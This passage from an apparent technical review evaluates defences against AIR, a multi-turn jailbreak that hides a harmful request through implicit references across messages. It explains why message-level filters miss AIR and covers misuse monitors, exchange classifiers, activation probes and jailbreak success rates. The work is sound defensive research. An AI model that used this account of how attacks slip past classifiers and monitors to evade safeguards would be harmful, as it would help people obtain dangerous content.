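The most promising defences check the whole conversation, including the model's answer, instead of one message at a time. AIR leaves all its parts in one conversation, so these defences have the evidence needed to detect the attack, but none of the studies cited here tested one on AIR. In 2024, Wu and colleagues tried three older defences on AIR, with poor results.

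### The test on AIR

Wu and colleagues took the last attempt at each of the 100 requests from their saved GPT-4o conversations. They tested each defence on the first message, and then on the conversation up to the second message, and counted the replies that contained a stock refusal phrase.

| Defence | Refusals, first message | Refusals, second message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| SmoothLLM | 9% | 9% |
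| Perplexity filter | 8% | 8% |
| Erase-and-Check | 4% | 30% |

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. This works against attacks that append a string of near-gibberish to a request, because changing a few characters can stop the string from working. AIR uses ordinary sentences, which a model can still read despite some typos.

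A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model would be unlikely to produce. For a message of N tokens, perplexity is:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Random strings score far higher than normal prose, so the filter can reject them. An AIR message is normal prose, so its score should be in the normal range.

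Erase-and-Check deletes tokens from a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains, to strip away an attacker's additions until only the harmful request is left. AIR's first message contains no complete harmful request for the filter to find. Erase-and-Check did better on the second message, possibly because the conversation by then also includes the model's first reply.

The rise from 10% to 30% is too large to be chance, but the other, smaller differences could be. Even a 30% refusal rate would do little against an attacker who can retry. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of being refused, the attacker would need only about 1.4 times as many attempts.

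The test also relied only on refusal phrases, which are a poor guide to whether a reply is harmful. Wu and colleagues ran no harmless requests through the defences, so the false-alarm rates are unknown. Because each attack stopped at its first success, most of the saved conversations had already got past GPT-4o, which makes them a harder sample than AIR attempts in general.

Wu and colleagues chose these defences because they leave the model unchanged. Retraining can make a model perform worse and become more likely to refuse harmless requests. Wu and colleagues call for future models to recognise harmful intent hidden in context, but they don't propose a defence that would do this.

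### What a monitor can see

An implicit reference works only if the model can still read the earlier text, so both of AIR's messages must be in the same conversation. Even when Wu and colleagues started a conversation on one model and finished it on another, the second model received the earlier text. A conversation-level monitor, which judges the whole exchange rather than a single message, can therefore read everything the model reads.

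When a harmful project is spread over unlinked conversations or accounts, no single conversation holds the evidence, so a monitor would first have to work out which requests belong together.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured how much the rest of the conversation helps a monitor. The benchmark includes 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks for an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email. Each task is a series of requests, typically seven for the harmful ones. A language model wrote the agent's replies and simulated the tools. In the main results, the same model also acted as the monitor and scored the agent's messages for suspicion from 1 to 10.

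The monitor caught 78.4% of the harmful conversations when it saw only the agent's current message, and 94.3% when it judged that message with the whole conversation in view. In both cases, it was allowed to flag up to 10% of the harmless conversations.

That is far too many for a public chatbot. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 conversations, the monitor would catch 94 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag up to 9,990 harmless ones, so up to about 99% of its flags would be wrong.

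The monitors were also bad at detecting when a conversation became harmful. Pramod and colleagues counted a monitor as successful only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. By that measure, the monitor that received the full conversation succeeded 43.3% of the time, and the best monitor 49.5%. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that caused no harm. A monitor for AIR with the same weakness might flag people who only wanted an introduction to a sensitive subject.

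Monitors that judged the agent's actions also raised false alarms when the agent refused. With most of the models that Pramod and colleagues tested, these monitors flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step. An operator who blocked users based on these flags would often be reacting to requests that the agent had already refused.

### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

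When AIR succeeds, the model's response contains the harmful content, so a safeguard can check the response, ideally together with the prompt.

Anthropic has published the most detailed results on this approach. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the company's first system, which used one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the answer without the prompt. The system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

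*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in this design. A harmful request split into fragments could get past the first classifier, and an answer could look harmless to the second because that classifier had not seen the prompt. The first weakness resembles the one AIR exploits.

An exchange classifier replaced the pair. It judges the prompt, then repeatedly checks the answer alongside the prompt as the model writes. Fragmented requests often became easier to detect once the model began answering, because the answer brought the fragments together. The same should happen in AIR, where the answer joins the subject to the action.

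Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the amount of computation the system uses in two steps. They first added a small classifier that screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. They later replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple detector that reads the guarded model's internal activity.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Production queries refused |
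|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The jailbreak figures come from people paid to attack the systems. They tried to get detailed answers to eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

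Such successes were rare. The attackers found 13 against the older design and 2, 5 and 1 against the three systems that read the whole exchange, so the differences between individual systems could easily be chance. Together, those three systems allowed 8 in about 993,000 attempts, while the older design allowed 13 in 695,000. That is better evidence that context helps, although the guarded models, the questions and the rewards for attackers also changed.

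In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, no attack got the final system to answer all eight questions at that level of detail. But experts outside the paid programme found attacks that did so on the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The final system refused one query in 2,000 during a month-long trial on real traffic. That figure includes any correct refusals, so the system wrongly refused at most one query in 2,000.

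These results apply only to weapons of mass destruction. Most requests in the AIR experiments concerned other subjects, such as fraud and disinformation. Developers could train similar classifiers for these subjects, but the false-alarm rate would probably rise, because many more harmless conversations touch on them.

### Training the model to judge its answer

OpenAI has changed how it trains the model itself. In the method that Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions, the model first learns to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Further training then rewards each answer according to:

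$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A very helpful answer that seriously breaks the policy has s = 0 and scores 0. A safe but partial answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 scores 0.6.

Safe-completion training seems well suited to AIR, because the attack's prompts look more innocent than the answers they produce. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of answers as safe for the model trained with safe-completions, against 87% for the one trained to refuse. GPT-5 Thinking, which also had safe-completion training, scored 90% against 85% for o3, but those two models differ in many other ways.

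The new training also seems to make failures less serious. On prompts about dangerous biology, an automated grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, but only 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. However, in the comparison of matched models, safe-completions did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

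They do not report how often either method wrongly refused harmless requests. Reviewers found GPT-5 Thinking's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%. This suggests that the added safety did not come from refusing more, although these preferences don't measure how often harmless requests were refused.

AIR had a 78% success rate against GPT-5.1 in Fang and colleagues' tests, which gives some reason to doubt safe-completions as a defence. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 after adopting safe-completions for GPT-5. If GPT-5.1 had the same kind of training, as seems likely, the training did not stop AIR. It may still have reduced the success rate, but nobody can tell without testing a matched model that lacks the training.

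### Resolving the reference first

Another option is to have a model replace each reference in the conversation with what it refers to, then pass the result to a safety classifier. In the earlier example about bread, "how to make it at home" would become "how to make sourdough bread at home". If the subject were harmful, the same step would turn the hidden request into an explicit one, which refusal training and ordinary filters handle best.

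The rewriting technique is already established. The system in the 2019 study of Chinese conversations mentioned earlier fills in what speakers leave out, although its purpose was to improve dialogue rather than safety.

Among the defences in the studies cited here, intention analysis, in which a language model states the user's intent before it answers, comes closest to addressing AIR. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained to recognise intent this way. That model caught far fewer attacks than the paper's own system at the same false-alarm rate, and its slowest responses took close to a second under load.

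That result is weak evidence about AIR, because Sun and colleagues used harmful projects split into separate questions and gave the model one at a time, with no earlier text from which it could have recovered the intent. AIR's first message contains both the subject and the reference to it, so intention analysis would have a much better chance of recovering the intent. It would still need the earlier conversation to make sense of the second message.

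### Reading the model's activations

To write the harmful passage in AIR, the model has to work out what the reference means, so its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) might reveal the combined request.

The probe in Anthropic's final system reads activations in this way. For each token t, it computes:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

ψ contains the activations from all the model's layers, W and b are values learned from labelled exchanges, and σ turns the result into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores of neighbouring tokens so that one odd token does not trigger a refusal. With a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe alone in a test on about 7,000 saved exchanges from attackers. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests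 more often than the separate classifiers did. The final system therefore uses it only to select about 5.5% of traffic for a closer look and to contribute to the verdict on those exchanges.

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to split a model's activations into two parts, one for the prompt's goal (what it asks for) and one for its framing (how it presents the request). The network learned from a collection of 6,269 prompts built for the paper, using pairs that have either the same goal with different framings or the same framing with different goals.

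Their detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing part. It first learns how framing varies across about 1,200 harmless prompts, then scores a new prompt by how far it departs from that pattern:

$$s(x) = \lVert z_f(x) - PP^\top z_f(x) \rVert^2$$

The vector z_f is the prompt's framing, rescaled so that normal variation counts equally in every direction. P represents the main directions in which harmless framings vary, so subtracting the second term leaves the part of z_f that lies outside those directions. FrameShield flags a prompt if the size of this remainder is above a threshold that 95% of harmless prompts should fall below.

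The version of FrameShield that picks the most informative layer classified 74% to 94% of prompts correctly, depending on which of eight models it was used on. An earlier activation-based detector classified 59% to 75% correctly. Farzam and colleagues do not report separate detection and false-alarm rates for this comparison. The threshold implies that FrameShield would wrongly flag about 5% of harmless prompts, which is 100 times the share of queries that Anthropic's final system refused.

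FrameShield's training prompts keep the goal fixed and disguise it, for example as a scene in a film script. AIR instead divides the goal between plain writing tasks that resemble many harmless requests. The goal part of the activations might therefore be more useful against AIR than the framing part, but Farzam and colleagues did not build a detector from it.

### Requests spread over many conversations

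TwinGate addresses the harder problem of related requests that have no account or session linking them. It uses two small language models to turn each request into vectors. The first model captures the request's wording and topic. Sun and colleagues trained the second to place fragments of the same harmful project close together, even if their topics differ, and to keep harmless requests away from them.

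The system first checks whether the wording nearly matches an earlier request. If it does, TwinGate reuses the earlier decision, which prevents popular harmless questions from looking like a coordinated attack. Otherwise it compares the new request's intent vector, z_t, with the stored vectors of all earlier requests, and blocks the request if:

$$\max_{j<t}\,(z_t \cdot z_j) > \tau$$

The product measures how similar two requests are in apparent intent, and τ is a threshold that the researchers set on separate data.

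Sun and colleagues tested TwinGate on a simulated stream of mixed requests that included harmful projects absent from its training data. It blocked at least one request in more than 76% of those projects and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests, whereas a monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests had a false-alarm rate above 10%. Against an automated attacker that adjusted its requests as it went, TwinGate cut the attacker's success rate from about 99% to 9%, or to at most 18% when the attacker knew how the defence worked.

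In one test, TwinGate first blocked a request at the 2.65th request on average, so an attacker would usually get an answer or two before being blocked. It can handle about 1,700 requests per second, and at that load a false alarm rate of 0.2% would mean wrongly blocking about three requests every second. It also has to store information about everyone's past requests, which raises privacy concerns, although it worked nearly as well with storage for only a quarter of the traffic.

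TwinGate would be poorly suited to defending against AIR because it evaluates each request separately, and AIR's second message means little without the rest of the conversation. An operator concerned about both AIR and the attacks TwinGate targets would also need a monitor that covers whole conversations.

### How hard jailbreaking is now

Jailbreaking has become much harder in some areas, but it remains possible. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after the release of GPT-5, Davies described two years of attacks by his team at the UK AI Security Institute. The team had broken every model it tested. One took about 10 minutes, with an attack that was already public, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

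Davies credits targeted work by developers, such as separate classifiers and extra training, rather than the models' growing ability. More capable models were only slightly more robust in a public competition that the institute helped run. Protection also varied by type of request. One model withstood attempts to get help with biological misuse for about five hours, but attempts at other kinds of harmful request succeeded in about 10 minutes. Most of the requests in the AIR experiments belong to the less protected categories.

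Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), likewise argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them.
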